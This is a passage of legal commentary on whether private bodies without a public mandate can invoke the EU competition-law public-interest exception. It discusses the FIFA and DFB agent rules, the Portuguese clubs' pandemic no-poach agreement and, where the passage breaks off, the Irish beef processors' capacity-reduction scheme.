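FIFA already required agents to hold a licence in the 1990s. Laurent Piau complained to the European Commission about the licensing rules in 1998, objecting among other things to the required bank guarantee of 200,000 Swiss francs. FIFA relaxed its rules, the Commission rejected the complaint in 2002, and Piau challenged the rejection in the General Court. CEEMC (2023) reprints the resulting judgment, *Piau v Commission* (2005), between the judgments in *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*.

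The General Court dismissed Piau's case but doubted FIFA's authority. The licence regulated an economic activity on the edge of sport rather than sport itself, and it affected people's freedom to work. In the court's view, regulating an economic activity was in principle a task for public authorities, and a private body that did so without delegated power could not simply be assumed to comply with EU law.

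The court did not pursue this doubt. The Member States had hardly any rules on agents, and Piau's complaint concerned competition law, so the court asked only whether the licence infringed that law. It accepted the Commission's view that the licence could qualify for exemption under what is now Article 101(3), because it raised standards among agents and protected players, whose careers are short.

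*Meca-Medina*, decided 18 months later, left the matter open. A lawyer could accept an anti-doping rule, which governs athletes in competition, and still doubt a licensing rule for agents, which governs a business alongside the sport. A paper presented by the economic consultancy Compass Lexecon (2024) argued that the Court would probably still have to address FIFA's authority to regulate agents, and that it should take a narrow view of the aims FIFA could invoke.

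### Germany's rules on agents

FIFA gave up its licence in 2015 and left more regulation to national associations. Germany's football association, the Deutscher Fußball-Bund (DFB), brought its own rules into force that April. In *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes the DFB as an umbrella organisation of 27 associations, with more than 25,000 clubs and 7 million members.

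The DFB addressed the rules to clubs and players. The clubs in the top two divisions had to follow them as members of the German football league, and players accepted them in their licence agreements. Agents did not have to join any organisation, but they had to register and sign a declaration submitting to the rules of FIFA, the DFB and the league and to the DFB's jurisdiction. An agent who refused to sign would have found it hard to do business in professional football, because clubs and players faced penalties if they broke the rules.

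Other provisions limited what agents could earn. An agent who brought a player to a club could not take a share of what the club made by later selling him, and nobody could pay an agent commission on the transfer of a minor. Clubs and players also had to disclose what they paid agents. In 2018 a circular from the league's subsidiary barred clubs that used an agent to sell a player from paying the agent a percentage of the transfer fee. They could still pay a flat sum or one that rose in steps with the fee. For example, a club could promise its agent €300,000, rising to €400,000 if the fee passed €12 million, but not 3% of the fee.

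The consultancy ROGON, its founder and the Austrian agency MVI Management sued the DFB in Frankfurt and won in part. The Higher Regional Court ordered the DFB to stop making registration conditional on submission to the football bodies' rules, and to let clubs agree commissions based on a percentage of later transfer fees. Both sides appealed to the German Federal Court of Justice.

The federal judges thought that the rules restricted competition but were unsure whether the exception applied. They divided the earlier cases into two groups: those on professional bodies with an express power to regulate, and those on the Olympic Committee and sports federations, whose rules had concerned the organisation of sport and the federations' internal relations. The DFB's rules on agents belonged to neither group. Some commentators would have denied the exception to rules that affect non-members in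 a market outside the sporting competition, while others thought any material link to the sporting competition was enough.

### The missing authorisation

At the hearing in Luxembourg, the judges asked the German Government whether the DFB had regulatory power. The government replied that the German legislature had not expressly authorised the DFB to adopt the rules.

On Janssen and Kloosterhuis's theory, this reply should have defeated the DFB's claim, because no legislature had entrusted it with the task. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead concluded that, because the DFB had no such power, it had not passed the public-authority test and Article 101 could apply to its rules. The Court then considered whether the exception was available.

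It also explained why rules about agents can amount to coordination between clubs. Agents' fees are a cost for the clubs, and agents influence who plays for which team. A team's results affect how well its club competes for ticket sales and sponsors. The rules could also affect trade between Member States, because they might, for example, deter an Austrian agent from offering services in Germany.

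The Court allowed the exception on three conditions:

1. The federation adopted the rules as an undertaking or an association of undertakings, and the rules are capable of affecting trade between Member States.
2. The rules do not restrict competition by object.
3. The rules pursue legitimate objectives in the public interest by suitable, necessary and proportionate means.

None of these conditions requires a public mandate. In fact, a body can meet the first only if it was not exercising public power when it made the rules.

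*ROGON* implies that a public mandate is unnecessary, although the Court never said so expressly and the German judges had asked about rules affecting outsiders, not about mandates. The Court recorded that the DFB had no mandate. If a mandate were a condition, the DFB would have been ineligible from the start, and the Court would have had no reason to send the case back for a detailed assessment of necessity and proportionality. The case therefore supports Monti's reading of *Wouters* over both Janssen and Kloosterhuis's theory and the strict version of regulatory ancillarity.

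The ruling's reach beyond sport is less certain. The Court's answer refers to "regulations adopted by a sports federation", and the DFB had long governed German football in practice. The judgment's general statement of the exception is broader, covering agreements between undertakings as well as decisions by associations. A private body in another industry could rely on that statement, but it would be asking a court to apply the reasoning to facts the judges did not have before them.

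### Why the rules could reach outsiders

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the German judges' question by going through the steps of the test. It found that a rule does not automatically fail any step just because it affects non-members. Such an effect does not make the rule harmful by its nature. The rule can still pursue a legitimate objective, and there may be no less restrictive way to achieve it. The effect also does not by itself eliminate all competition in the non-members' market.

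The Court then argued that a federation may sometimes have to adopt rules that affect outsiders and have implications for the whole "ecosystem" it regulates. In professional football, clubs, federations, players and agents have to interact and to some extent cooperate to keep the sport viable and attractive. All of them would lose if matches were dull or hard to watch. Rules on agents can therefore still relate to the integrity of competitions even though they also affect agents.

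The ban on sharing in later transfer proceeds shows why this can be so. An agent who is due a share of a player's next transfer fee gains when the player leaves, whether or not the move is good for the player or the team. The DFB can address its ban to the clubs alone, but the agent still loses the income, and any effective version of the rule would affect agents.

The ecosystem argument would be dangerous if it did more than remove an automatic bar, because most industries depend on their suppliers. Carmakers could agree on what they will pay for brakes and justify it by saying that they and the brake makers all suffer if drivers lose confidence in cars. Interdependence can make a rule eligible for the exception, but under the Court's other conditions the carmakers would still have to show that their agreement did not restrict competition by object and that safety required it. An agreement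 among buyers on what to pay would probably fail the first of these conditions.

The German judges had also asked whether they must test every provision separately. The Court said that provisions with different objectives or effects need separate assessments, while provisions that are inseparable from or ancillary to others should be assessed together. The DFB could not, for example, defend the circular's ban on percentage fees by pointing to how its rules benefit minors.

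### Emiliou's narrower exception

Advocate General Emiliou had proposed tighter limits in May 2025, in his Opinions on the DFB's rules, FIFA's rules and an agreement between Portuguese clubs. *Sports governing bodies are limited in their self-regulation* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, presents the three Opinions together. Monti, discussing them in *Justifications for Anticompetitive Agreements* (Wolters Kluwer), writes that Emiliou wanted safeguards to keep the exception from becoming a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for self-governing bodies.

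Under the first safeguard, Emiliou would have allowed the exception only if public authorities had assigned the body responsibility for a public-interest objective or had "acknowledged and accepted" its self-regulation. This was a compromise between the strict theories and Monti's. It would have covered the Dutch Bar and also the Olympic Committee, which governments have long treated as the regulator of its field. It would have excluded a group of firms that had appointed itself as a regulator.

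Later in the *ROGON* Opinion, however, Emiliou said that authorities could express their acceptance "by simple tolerance". Monti objects that the requirement has no meaning if a Member State's silence is enough. He regrets this because a real requirement could have been a useful limit, showing whether the state had an interest in protecting the public good that the body invoked.

His objection seems right, although European governments have known for decades that football bodies regulate agents, and a government that knows this and chooses not to legislate has arguably made a decision. But a government may also do nothing because it has never heard of a scheme or has other priorities. "Simple tolerance" covers all of these cases, so almost any association whose rules have been in place for a few years could claim it.

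Emiliou would also have limited the exception to rules closely related to the body's core activity. On Monti's account, FIFA could make rules to protect young athletes but perhaps not to protect the environment, because balancing different public interests is a matter for public authorities. Monti finds this contradictory and asks why, if only the state may decide what the public interest requires, it delegates any of that task to self-regulating bodies. He thinks the International Skating Union should be able to forbid skating events in Qatar because cooling a rink in the desert harms the environment.

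Monti's example shows less than he suggests. The energy a rink uses is a consequence of skating, so a rule about it could satisfy a sensible version of Emiliou's requirement. The requirement would matter more if the skating union told skaters which airlines to use or which banks could sponsor them. The union has no special knowledge of those subjects, so a court would have good reason to doubt that it had weighed the interests competently.

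As a further procedural safeguard, the body had to pursue the public interest transparently, and the influence of third parties on its decisions was relevant. The more opportunity FIFA gave agents for "genuine and meaningful participation", the more readily a court could find the resulting restrictions necessary and proportionate. Such participation would have given agents some influence over rules made by a federation in which they have no vote.

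Finally, rules could affect non-members only if their services had a "direct and significant influence" on the body's core activities. Agents would easily meet that requirement, since they help decide who plays where, but a firm that prints a club's tickets probably would not. Monti does not consider the extension to non-members new, because the Dutch Bar's rule in *Wouters* affected accountants.

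### What the Court took from the Opinion

In *ROGON*, the Court of Justice of the European Union cited and adopted Emiliou's account of how clubs, federations, players and agents depend on one another, and his warning against artificially splitting up rules that belong together. His other limits do not appear among the Court's three conditions, but the Court did not expressly reject any of them.

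The Court did not mention the requirement of assignment or acceptance. The outcome does not show what the judges thought of that requirement, because the DFB would probably have met its diluted form: the DFB's rules had been in force since 2015 and the German legislature had not stopped it. But the Court listed the conditions under which the exception can apply, and a national court that also required such recognition would be adding a condition of its own. Recognition may still be useful as evidence, since a federation whose role a ministry has openly accepted will find it easier to persuade a judge that its aims are public.

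The Court called the link to the body's core activity "not decisive" when it answered the German judges' second question. It meant only that the closeness of a rule to the federation's activity does not determine whether to assess that rule separately or with others. It did not rule that a federation may regulate anything it likes. In the passage on the ecosystem, the Court connected the rules on agents to the integrity of sporting competitions, which is central to the DFB's work. A future court could still use a weak connection as a reason to doubt that a measure is suitable or necessary.

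Under the Court's test, a body can also invoke the justification without having consulted the people it restricts, but consultation may affect whether the justification succeeds. Agents know their business and can say whether a duty to disclose a conflict of interest would work as well as a ban. A federation that never asked them will find it harder to prove that no milder measure was available.

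The Court accepted Emiliou's idea about non-members but did not adopt his requirement of a "direct and significant influence" on the core activity. It asked instead whether the effects on outsiders may be necessary for the objective. A rule with only a remote connection to the sport would probably fail this test too, but on its merits rather than because the regulator was ineligible.

### FIFA's plea without a mandate

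FIFA adopted new rules on agents in December 2022. They made a licence compulsory, as the rules that Piau challenged had done, although Mario Chaparro Yedro's *El TJUE y el Reglamento sobre Agentes de Fútbol* describes the new licence as the first in world football. They also capped agents' fees, limited when agents could act for several parties in one transaction, and required clients to pay their agents themselves. An agent who is vice-president of an agents' association and his company, RRC Sports, asked the regional court in Mainz to stop FIFA applying 13 of the provisions. In 2023 FIFA suspended part of the rules worldwide until the European Court of Justice had answered the Mainz court's questions, as the law firm Withers recounts in *The FIFA Football Agent Regulations under scrutiny by the Court of Justice* (2026).

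The Mainz court had a doubt similar to that of the federal judges in the DFB's case. It was unsure whether the exception could apply, because FIFA's aims did not directly concern the organisation and conduct of matches.

In *RRC Sports*, decided on 16 July 2026, the Court considered that FIFA could pursue legitimate objectives in its rules even though public authorities had never mandated it to regulate in the public interest, according to the law firm White & Case in *Three football cases before the CJEU*. If that summary is accurate, *RRC Sports* addresses the mandate more directly than *ROGON*. It also largely answers the doubt in *Piau*, since both cases concern the same organisation and occupation.

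The exact wording matters because holding that a mandate is irrelevant is different from holding that its absence is no obstacle for an established world federation. The Court of Justice's press release, *The Court of Justice rules on whether FIFA's rules relating to agents* (2026), does not address the mandate, but it leaves the Mainz court to assess whether FIFA's rules "may be considered to be justified" under the prohibition on cartels. This would make little sense if a body without a mandate could not plead a justification at all. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *ROGON, RRC Sports and the football ecosystem*, reports that the Court repeated the test from *ROGON* and found that the exception could apply even though the rules did not concern the functioning of competitions.

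FIFA took the judgment as confirmation of its role as regulator of the transfer system. Withers cautions that the Court did not give FIFA unlimited power and made several of the rules depend on necessity, proportionality and consistency with their objectives. FIFA therefore keeps its practical authority over agents, subject to legal limits and review, but the judgment did not make it a public power.

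### Public aims and purely economic ones

FIFA had defended its rules partly as a way to correct a market in which clients knew too little about agents and agents' earnings were not transparent. White & Case report that the Court refused to count these aims under the exception because they were purely economic. It accepted as non-economic the aims of setting minimum professional and ethical standards, protecting clients from unethical conduct, protecting inexperienced players, and maintaining the continuity of squads during a season.

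Janssen and Kloosterhuis also thought that bodies without a delegated task should make arguments about asymmetric information under Article 101(3), but their reason differed from the one in *RRC Sports*, where the obstacle was the nature of the aim rather than FIFA's lack of a mandate.

Economic aims are hard to distinguish from wider ones. An 18-year-old who signs with a dishonest agent often does so because he cannot tell good agents from bad ones. An economist would call this asymmetric information, and a federation could describe the same facts as the exploitation of inexperienced players. If wording decided the matter, every well-advised association would stop using economic terms. The Court guarded against this to some extent. As Macfarlanes explain, the national judges must check whether FIFA's rules really serve the wider aims or whether FIFA has diverted them to purely economic goals.

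The distinction comes from free-movement law, under which a purely economic aim has long been insufficient to justify a restriction. *RRC Sports* therefore supports Monti's comparison of the exception with free-movement law, a comparison Weatherill also made for Wolters Kluwer in 2024.

Another judgment of the same day concerned two former Juventus directors, whom the Italian football federation had banned from professional activities for 24 months over artificial capital gains of more than €60 million. The federation is a private association, and the Italian Olympic committee, which upheld the bans, is a public body. White & Case report that the Court applied the free-movement rules to both and considered it irrelevant whether public or private law governed them. The Court accepted that a ban for false accounts could serve the proper conduct of competitions, provided that the rules behind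 it were proportionate. It found the questions on competition law inadmissible, so the judgment does not interpret Article 101, but it fits the approach in *ROGON* and *RRC Sports*.

### The rules that may survive

FIFA's limits on agents acting for several parties are its most defensible rules. An agent who represents both a player and the club selling him has one client who may want a quick move and another who wants the highest price. FIFA prohibits this, but it allows an agent to act for both the player and the buying club if both expressly consent. Withers conclude that the Court has already recognised preventing such conflicts as a legitimate objective. The Mainz court still has to decide whether disclosure or informed consent would protect clients equally well. FIFA's own exception may make its case harder, because it will have to explain why consent is an adequate safeguard when an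 agent acts for the player and the buying club but not when the agent acts for the player and the selling club.

More surprisingly, the Court declined to classify FIFA's cap on fees as a restriction of competition by object. In 2024 it had held that Bulgarian lawyers imposed such a restriction when they set their own minimum fees. FIFA's cap also concerns price, and the clubs that belong to its national associations are among the customers who pay the fees. According to White & Case, the Court reasoned that the cap did not impose a rigid ceiling and left room for competition on price and quality.

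The ceiling varies because FIFA sets it as a percentage of the player's pay or of the transfer fee. If the cap were 5%, an agent could earn up to €50,000 on a salary of €1 million and up to €100,000 on €2 million, and could always charge less. This flexibility distinguishes the cap from the Bulgarian fees, which prevented lawyers from undercutting one another, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about buyers. In any deal, the agent still faces a maximum that an association of customers has helped to set.

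Chaparro Yedro reports that the Court considered the cap suitable for protecting clients because it may keep agents from pursuing interests contrary to those of their clients. An agent who can earn an exceptional fee from one club has an incentive to steer a player there, and a cap reduces that incentive. The Court of Arbitration for Sport had reached a similar view in an earlier challenge, finding that the cap restricted competition only by effect and that the contested provisions met the conditions of the exception. The Mainz court must still decide whether a milder measure, such as telling the player exactly what each club has offered the agent, would be as effective.

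### Two rules that failed

The Court found that two of FIFA's rules restricted competition by object, so the exception did not apply to them. It left other questions to the court in Mainz.

The first rule took away fees that agents had already earned. Suppose an agent negotiates a four-year contract for a player and is to receive €50,000 a year while it runs. After two years the player, who now has a different agent, moves to another club. Under FIFA's rule the first agent lost the remaining €100,000, although he had done all the work and had nothing to do with the second move. The Court called this arbitrary. Withers point out that Emiliou had assessed the commission rules together, by their effects, whereas the Court considered this one separately and condemned it. An arbitrary provision can therefore be unlawful even if the set of rules it belongs to is legitimate.

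Under the second rule, if a player already had an exclusive agent, other agents could contact the player or sign a contract with them only in the last two months of the existing agreement. If the agreement ran until the end of December, a rival had to wait until November, but the current agent could offer a renewal in June. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered that this gave the current agent an undue advantage.

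FIFA said that the rule gave players a clear period in which to choose an agent. The Court replied that FIFA was not pursuing this aim coherently, because the current agent did not have to respect the period. A player who renewed with his current agent in June would never reach the period meant to protect his choice. The rule failed under Article 101(3) for the same reason. According to White & Case, the Court considered that such an asymmetrical rule could not generate any efficiency gain.

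A third provision, on disclosure, failed at a later stage. FIFA may collect information to check that agents follow its rules, but it also planned to disclose details of every transaction, including fees. Chaparro Yedro notes that this seemed to let competitors see what each agent was earning. Anonymous data could have served the purpose, so the disclosure went further than necessary and the exception did not cover it. Any association that collects its members' commercial data for a public purpose runs a similar risk if it then shares the data among competitors.

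### Whose interests FIFA serves

Unlike the skating union, which competed with other organisers, FIFA does not compete with the agents it regulates. But the clubs pay agents and gain when agents earn less. The Court dealt with this problem under Article 102, on abuse of dominance. It found that FIFA may be dominant in the market for agents' services because of its power to regulate, supervise and punish.

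White & Case describe two ways FIFA could abuse that position. It could use its rules to steer the market for agents' services in the economic interests of clubs and leagues, or it could adopt rules that harm agents much more than those a reasonably capable federation would have chosen for the same objectives. Chaparro Yedro considers the warning about clubs' interests one of the most important passages for the future. The fee cap is especially vulnerable on this ground because clubs may keep the money it takes from agents.

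The warning partly makes up for FIFA's lack of a public mandate. The Court told the Mainz court to examine who benefits from the way FIFA regulates agents, though it did not ask who had authorised FIFA to regulate them. A private regulator can formally pass the public-interest test and still face liability if its rules mainly transfer money to its own members.

After the judgment, FIFA said it would invite agents' representatives to a meeting to try to agree on a solution before a new transfer system takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Court had not required such talks, but they resemble the participation that Emiliou proposed. They could also produce useful evidence for the Mainz court, since agents who help write a rule would find it hard to argue later that alternatives were not considered.

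## An agreement among rivals backed by their league: Portuguese football clubs

FIFA and the German football association had long regulated their sport when they claimed the exception, whereas football clubs are businesses that compete for players. In April 2020, nearly all the clubs in Portugal's top two divisions agreed not to hire players who left a rival because of the pandemic. In *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), the Court of Justice held that the exception can cover such an agreement if the clubs' league backed it and it does not restrict competition by object.

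### What the clubs agreed

The Portuguese Professional Football League is a private non-profit association. Its ordinary members are sports clubs (Emiliou, 2025, *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou*). It regulates and organises professional football under powers delegated by the Portuguese Football Federation, so their immediate source is another football body rather than the state. The Court did not ask where the federation had obtained them.

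On 12 March 2020 the league suspended both divisions with ten rounds of matches left. Many players' contracts were due to expire on 30 June, when the season should have ended. By 7 April, according to the league, the players' union had agreed to extend those contracts until the last match. The league and the union had not agreed on pay cuts.

That same day, the presidents of the First Division clubs met the league's president by videoconference. The league then announced that "no club will hire a player who unilaterally terminates his employment contract" on the grounds of difficulties caused by the pandemic or by the extension of the season. The Second Division clubs joined the agreement the next day. A midfielder who ended his contract in May because the season was going to run into August could look for work abroad or in a lower division, but not with the First and Second Division clubs,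 which were the most likely to want him.

The Portuguese Competition Authority suspended the agreement on 26 May, and the league and the clubs accepted the suspension. In April 2022 the authority fined them about €11.3 million, according to the law firm Ashurst's *Moving the goalposts*. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) reports that the authority found that the agreement limited the clubs' ability to recruit and might also make matches worse for spectators and broadcasters. The league and clubs appealed to Portugal's specialised competition court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. The European Commission supported the authority, arguing that the agreement restricted competition by object whatever the economic context, and that the clubs had tried to use their market power over their employees during a crisis.

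### Why the agreement might not restrict competition by object

A no-poach agreement is a promise among employers not to hire one another's workers. The Court compared such agreements to the sharing of sources of supply, which Article 101(1) expressly mentions, because the employers divide the available workers among themselves. Workers lose bargaining power, and their pay may suffer even if the employers never discuss pay. The Court called the clubs' agreement a "manifest restriction" of competition for players. It held that national courts must treat such an agreement as a restriction by object unless its content, aims and context provide specific reasons not to.

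The Court then pointed to several possible reasons. Football clubs depend on their rivals in a way that most businesses do not, because a club without rivals would have nobody to play. A league table also means little if the teams change greatly between the first match and the last. The Court had accepted in *Lehtonen* (2000), a Belgian basketball case, that a sport may set transfer deadlines to protect the regularity of its competitions.

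The pandemic made this problem worse because the season could continue after its planned end. White & Case's *Offside on hiring* explains that transfer windows follow the calendar, so a rich club might have been able to hire other clubs' players for the last few matches. If the top team signed the second-placed team's best striker in July, it would strengthen itself and weaken its closest rival.

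The Portuguese court had concluded that the agreement aimed both to restrict competition for players and to keep squads stable so that competition on the pitch could resume fairly. The Court of Justice accepted that the second aim was objectively favourable to competition, and contrasted it with aims that may be legitimate but are "neutral from a competition standpoint". Competition Bulletin's *Tondela* (2026) infers that such neutral aims carry little or no weight when a court decides whether an agreement restricts competition by object.

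This contrast matters outside sport. If private laboratories agreed during an epidemic not to hire one another's technicians, so that none had to stop testing, they would be protecting public health without strengthening competition between them. They would find it harder than the football clubs to avoid a finding of restriction by object, although many people would think their aim more important.

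The Court was generous to the clubs when it described their second aim, because part of the danger it described was not covered by the agreement it was assessing. The Court said this aim included preventing clubs from hiring players whose contracts were about to expire, but the announced agreement covered only players who ended their contracts themselves. The league and the union dealt with expiring First Division contracts separately, by amending their collective agreement in June.

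### Why it matters that the clubs made the agreement

In paragraphs 70 to 72 of the judgment, the Court said that an agreement between clubs "cannot be equated" with the rules of sporting associations that are responsible for a sport under their statutes and under missions that public authorities have given them or recognise. The league's press releases indicated that the clubs themselves had originally adopted the measure. The Court reasoned that Article 101(1) requires each business to decide its own conduct, citing its Irish beef judgment of 2008, among others.

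The Court then softened the distinction, noting that the league's president had been present and that the league seemed to have supported and even endorsed the agreement, although the Portuguese court still had to verify this. In *A New EU Ruling on No-Poach Agreements in Sports*, Bill Batchelor and Michael J. Frese of the law firm Skadden conclude that a sports association's restrictions are more likely to be permissible than those that clubs adopt directly. They expect courts to look especially closely at clubs that act without their association's support.

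The distinction makes sense because clubs pay players' wages and gain if players have fewer employers to choose from, while a body responsible for the whole sport has other things to consider. But the difference is smaller for a league made up of the clubs, since largely the same people might vote for a league rule and for a private agreement. The league's procedures may still offer some protection, for example if it has to publish its rules and hear appeals.

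### Why the exception can still apply

In paragraph 95 the Court turned to the public-interest exception. The Portuguese authority and the Commission argued that the exception covered only rules that count as decisions by an association of undertakings. Monti had made the same assumption in his Wolters Kluwer article before the judgment. As Shardlow-Wrest, King and Lightbown (2026) point out in *Sunny side up*, this reading would have excluded the clubs' agreement, because the competition authority was examining an agreement between the clubs themselves, not a decision by the league as a regulator.

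The Court rejected that argument and held that the exception applies to any conduct by which an association and its members coordinate, "irrespective of what form that coordination may take". This is sensible because members can easily change the form of their coordination. If only an association's decisions qualified, the clubs could have gained a defence by turning the same sentence into a league resolution, without making players any better off.

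Paragraph 95 is consistent with paragraph 70 because the two address different questions. Paragraphs 70 to 72 help a court decide whether the agreement restricts competition by object. Paragraph 95 concerns whether the parties may plead the exception if the agreement does not. Lacking a public mission therefore doesn't disqualify the clubs from the exception, but it removes one reason for treating their agreement more leniently at the earlier stage.

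In his Opinion on the German agents' rules, Emiliou argued that a body could use the exception only if public authorities had assigned it its task or accepted its self-regulation. Paragraph 70 of the judgment similarly refers to missions that public authorities give or recognise, but the Court used that language only to assess the agreement's object. Paragraph 95 mentions the endorsement of the "competent national sporting association" and does not require the state to have recognised anyone.

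*CD Tondela* therefore gives little support to Janssen and Kloosterhuis, who would limit the exception to bodies with a task from the legislature. It also fits poorly with the looser version of regulatory ancillarity, which requires a body at least to regulate its field in practice. The clubs did not regulate football and had made only a single agreement for an emergency. A defender of that version could answer that the clubs shared in the league's regulatory role once it endorsed their agreement. The judgment is compatible with that answer, but the Court did not give it as a reason.

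### What the Portuguese court still has to decide

The Portuguese court must first decide whether the agreement restricted competition by object, and commentators disagree about which answer the Court of Justice expected. Ashurst thinks the Court suggested that such a finding was unlikely, because it stressed the agreement's unique context and pro-competitive aim. Hogan Lovells' *After the whistle for no-poach agreements* reads the judgment as favouring such a finding, and suggests that the clubs' near-total participation implicitly supports this view, since it left players with no realistic alternative employer in Portugal. Both readings have some support in the judgment, because the presumption is against the clubs but most of the context that the Court described favours them.

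If the Portuguese court finds no restriction by object, the clubs will need the exception only if the agreement had actual or potential anticompetitive effects. The authority did not have to prove such effects because it based its 2022 decision on the agreement's object. If the court finds them, the clubs must prove that the agreement was suitable, necessary and proportionate. The Court of Justice accepted that regular sporting competitions are a legitimate objective, but it left the rest of the assessment to the Portuguese court.

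Emiliou thought the clubs had a good case. According to Ashurst's summary of his Opinion, he considered that quick action was needed and that milder but equally effective measures were hard to identify. The effect on players was "relatively minor" because they could sign for a foreign club at any time, or for any Portuguese club after the season. However, the announcement gave no end date, so the clubs may have to prove that they understood the agreement to last only until the end of the season.

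Emiliou also proposed a more lenient approach to alternatives. According to Monti, he would have asked only whether the clubs might have considered something less restrictive, rather than whether they chose the least restrictive measure. The Court of Justice requires that no less restrictive measure would have been equally effective. Clifford Chance's *Can a No-Poach Agreement Be Justified?* (2026) compares this test with the indispensability requirement in Article 101(3), and warns that parties in sports cases may face a heavier burden than they had assumed.

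The agreement's treatment of unpaid players looks hard to defend under that stricter test. The Court of Justice accepted that a sport may prohibit players from leaving mid-season, but not when they have a valid reason, such as their club's failure to pay them. The announced agreement made no such exception. If a club lost its ticket income and stopped paying a player, he could end his contract, but no other club in the top two divisions would hire him if he gave the pandemic as the cause. This was a real risk in April 2020, because the league and the union had just failed to agree on pay.

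A milder rule might have let clubs hire these players but not field them until the next season. The players would have had a wage, and a rich club could not have used them to win the last matches. The rule would have been less effective in that a rich club could still have weakened a rival by offering its best player a job. The Portuguese court would have to decide how much that matters. It might also ask whether the league could have made such a rule in time. On 23 April, about two weeks after the agreement, the Portuguese government authorised sports associations to amend their rules for that season, which made an emergency agreement between clubs harder to justify from then on.

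Later events in the season also raise doubts about whether the agreement was necessary. The authority's suspension was to last 90 days from 26 May, and the federation set 2 August as the end of the season, so the clubs were due to finish the season without the agreement. This makes it harder to argue that the competition could not have survived without it, but does not prove that it was unnecessary in early April, when nobody knew whether football would resume or what the authorities would allow. The case was still pending in Portugal in late May 2026, according to Shardlow-Wrest and colleagues.

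### Does the ruling excuse benign cartels?

The commercial law blog Derecho Mercantil España's *Tondela Ruling* (2026) summarises the judgment as holding that cartels are prohibited unless they are benign. It objects that the Court identified a cartel and then excused it because of its context. It also doubts that football needs protection from rich clubs. It traces the idea of competitive balance to North American leagues, which restrict competition heavily through measures such as salary caps. It argues that European leagues without such restrictions are more competitive and more attractive to the public.

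The Court said that a court may limit its study of the context to what is strictly necessary when conduct is particularly harmful, as with market-sharing cartels. It compared no-poach agreements to the sharing of sources of supply, but then examined the football season and the pandemic at length. Competition Bulletin reasonably notes that the Court seemed to place the agreement in the most harmful category but still thought a detailed examination of the context could save it. A lawyer for an ordinary cartel could now ask for the same examination.

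But the ruling is narrower than the blog's summary. The Court did not hold that good aims make a cartel lawful. The clubs need specific reasons related to competition, and the Court said expressly that neither the pandemic nor the special nature of sport creates an exemption from Article 101(1). If the clubs succeed, the agreement avoids classification as a restriction by object, but it may still be unlawful because of its effects. The Court's press release, *Competition* (2026), cautiously and accurately describes the agreement as one that "can potentially be compatible" with EU law.

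The blog is also less opposed to benign cartels than its title suggests. It accepts that they exist and should escape the prohibition, preferably under Article 101(3), so it mainly objects to how the Court decides what counts as a restriction by object. It does not discuss paragraph 95, but it would judge coordination between an association's members as a cartel, and decisions by the association's own governing bodies under the rules on abuse of dominance.

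A pending case may show the limits of the Court's approach. In May 2025 a Lithuanian court asked the Court whether basketball clubs restricted competition by object when they agreed not to pay players' salaries during the pandemic (case C-324/25). Ashurst expects *CD Tondela* to be directly relevant. The basketball clubs may find it harder to argue that they wanted stable squads, since unpaid players have more reason to leave.

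### Rivals with no association behind them

The clubs had their league's support, and the Court did not decide how it would treat an agreement made without such support. Ashurst considers it unclear whether that agreement would be more likely to be classified as a restriction by object and less likely to qualify for the exception. Several other commentators mention an association when they describe the exception. Hogan Lovells refers to agreements under the umbrella of a professional or sporting body, and the law firm Slaughter and May to an agreement that a national sporting association supports. Emiliou's proposed answer had similarly referred to clubs that act with their association's acquiescence, according to the Portuguese firm SRS Legal.

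Rivals acting without an association cannot rely directly on paragraph 95, because it describes coordination between an association and its members. But they can rely on the Court's reason for it. The Court said that its conclusion was apparent from the wording of the exception in paragraph 91, which begins with the principle that not every "agreement between undertakings" that restricts freedom of action falls within the prohibition, and undertakings can make an agreement without an association. The general statement of the exception in *ROGON* also covers such agreements. The Court of Justice cited *CD Tondela* there for the conditions of the exception, but did not repeat paragraph 95 or its reference to an association.

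Rivals without an association can probably plead the exception. Requiring them to have one would achieve little, because companies could quickly found an association and have it endorse whatever they had already agreed. The requirement would protect the public only if the association had to have some real responsibility for its field, and the Court has not made that a condition. The opposite view remains arguable because *CD Tondela* and *ROGON* involved a football body's endorsement or rules, so the Court did not need to consider rivals acting alone.

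Being eligible for the exception would not help such rivals much. They could not cite a responsible body's support when a court examined the object of their agreement, and they would also need a public-interest objective. White & Case think that only certain types of market actors are likely to be able to use the exception, because commercial interests do not count as public-interest objectives. Hogan Lovells add that the exception is not formally limited to sport, but that businesses outside regulated sectors will rarely meet the public-interest condition.

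The football clubs could use the same aim in two arguments. Stable squads were favourable to competition, which helped the clubs argue that their agreement did not restrict it by object, and the regularity of sporting competitions was also a public interest under the exception. Few other industries have an aim that supports both arguments. Rivals who want to improve how their market works are likely to have an economic aim, and the Court held in *RRC Sports* that purely economic aims do not count under the exception. Rivals who want to protect health or safety have a public aim, but it is probably neutral for competition, so it will not help them much if their agreement looks like market-sharing. They have a better chance if their agreement does not resemble a cartel.

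## Voluntary trade associations: Irish beef processors and French farmers

Two groups in the beef trade acted through associations with government encouragement, but had no regulatory role. In Ireland, processors formed a society to close a quarter of the country's slaughtering capacity, as a ministerial task force had urged. In France, federations of farmers and slaughterers agreed minimum prices after a meeting the agriculture minister had requested. The EU courts found that both agreements restricted competition by object. The French federations relied on *Wouters*, but a court dismissed the argument in one sentence. The Irish processors do not seem to have raised it.

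### The Irish plan to close slaughterhouses

Trstenjak (2008) explains in *Opinion of Advocate General Trstenjak* that Irish meat companies had received generous support to build and upgrade plants regardless of demand for beef. They had also needed enough capacity for seasonal peaks, which later flattened when farmers began supplying cattle more evenly through the year. Capacity ended up about 32% above what the industry needed in its busiest weeks.

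The European Court of Justice's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008) describes official support for reducing the number of Irish beef processors. A 1998 study for the government and the industry recommended going from 20 processors to between four and six, with those that stayed compensating those that left. A task force set up by the agriculture minister reached similar conclusions in 1999 and proposed a compensation fund. The consultants, McKinsey, expected the industry to save 18 million Irish pounds, and another 14 million if it took further efficiency measures.

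In May 2002 the ten principal processors, which supplied about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS). They planned to remove about 25% of processing capacity, enough for 420,000 cattle a year. A company that left the industry had to put its plants out of use or sell them outside the island of Ireland, although the remaining companies could buy equipment as back-up or for spare parts. The departing company could not process beef on the same land for five years or compete with the remaining companies for two years.

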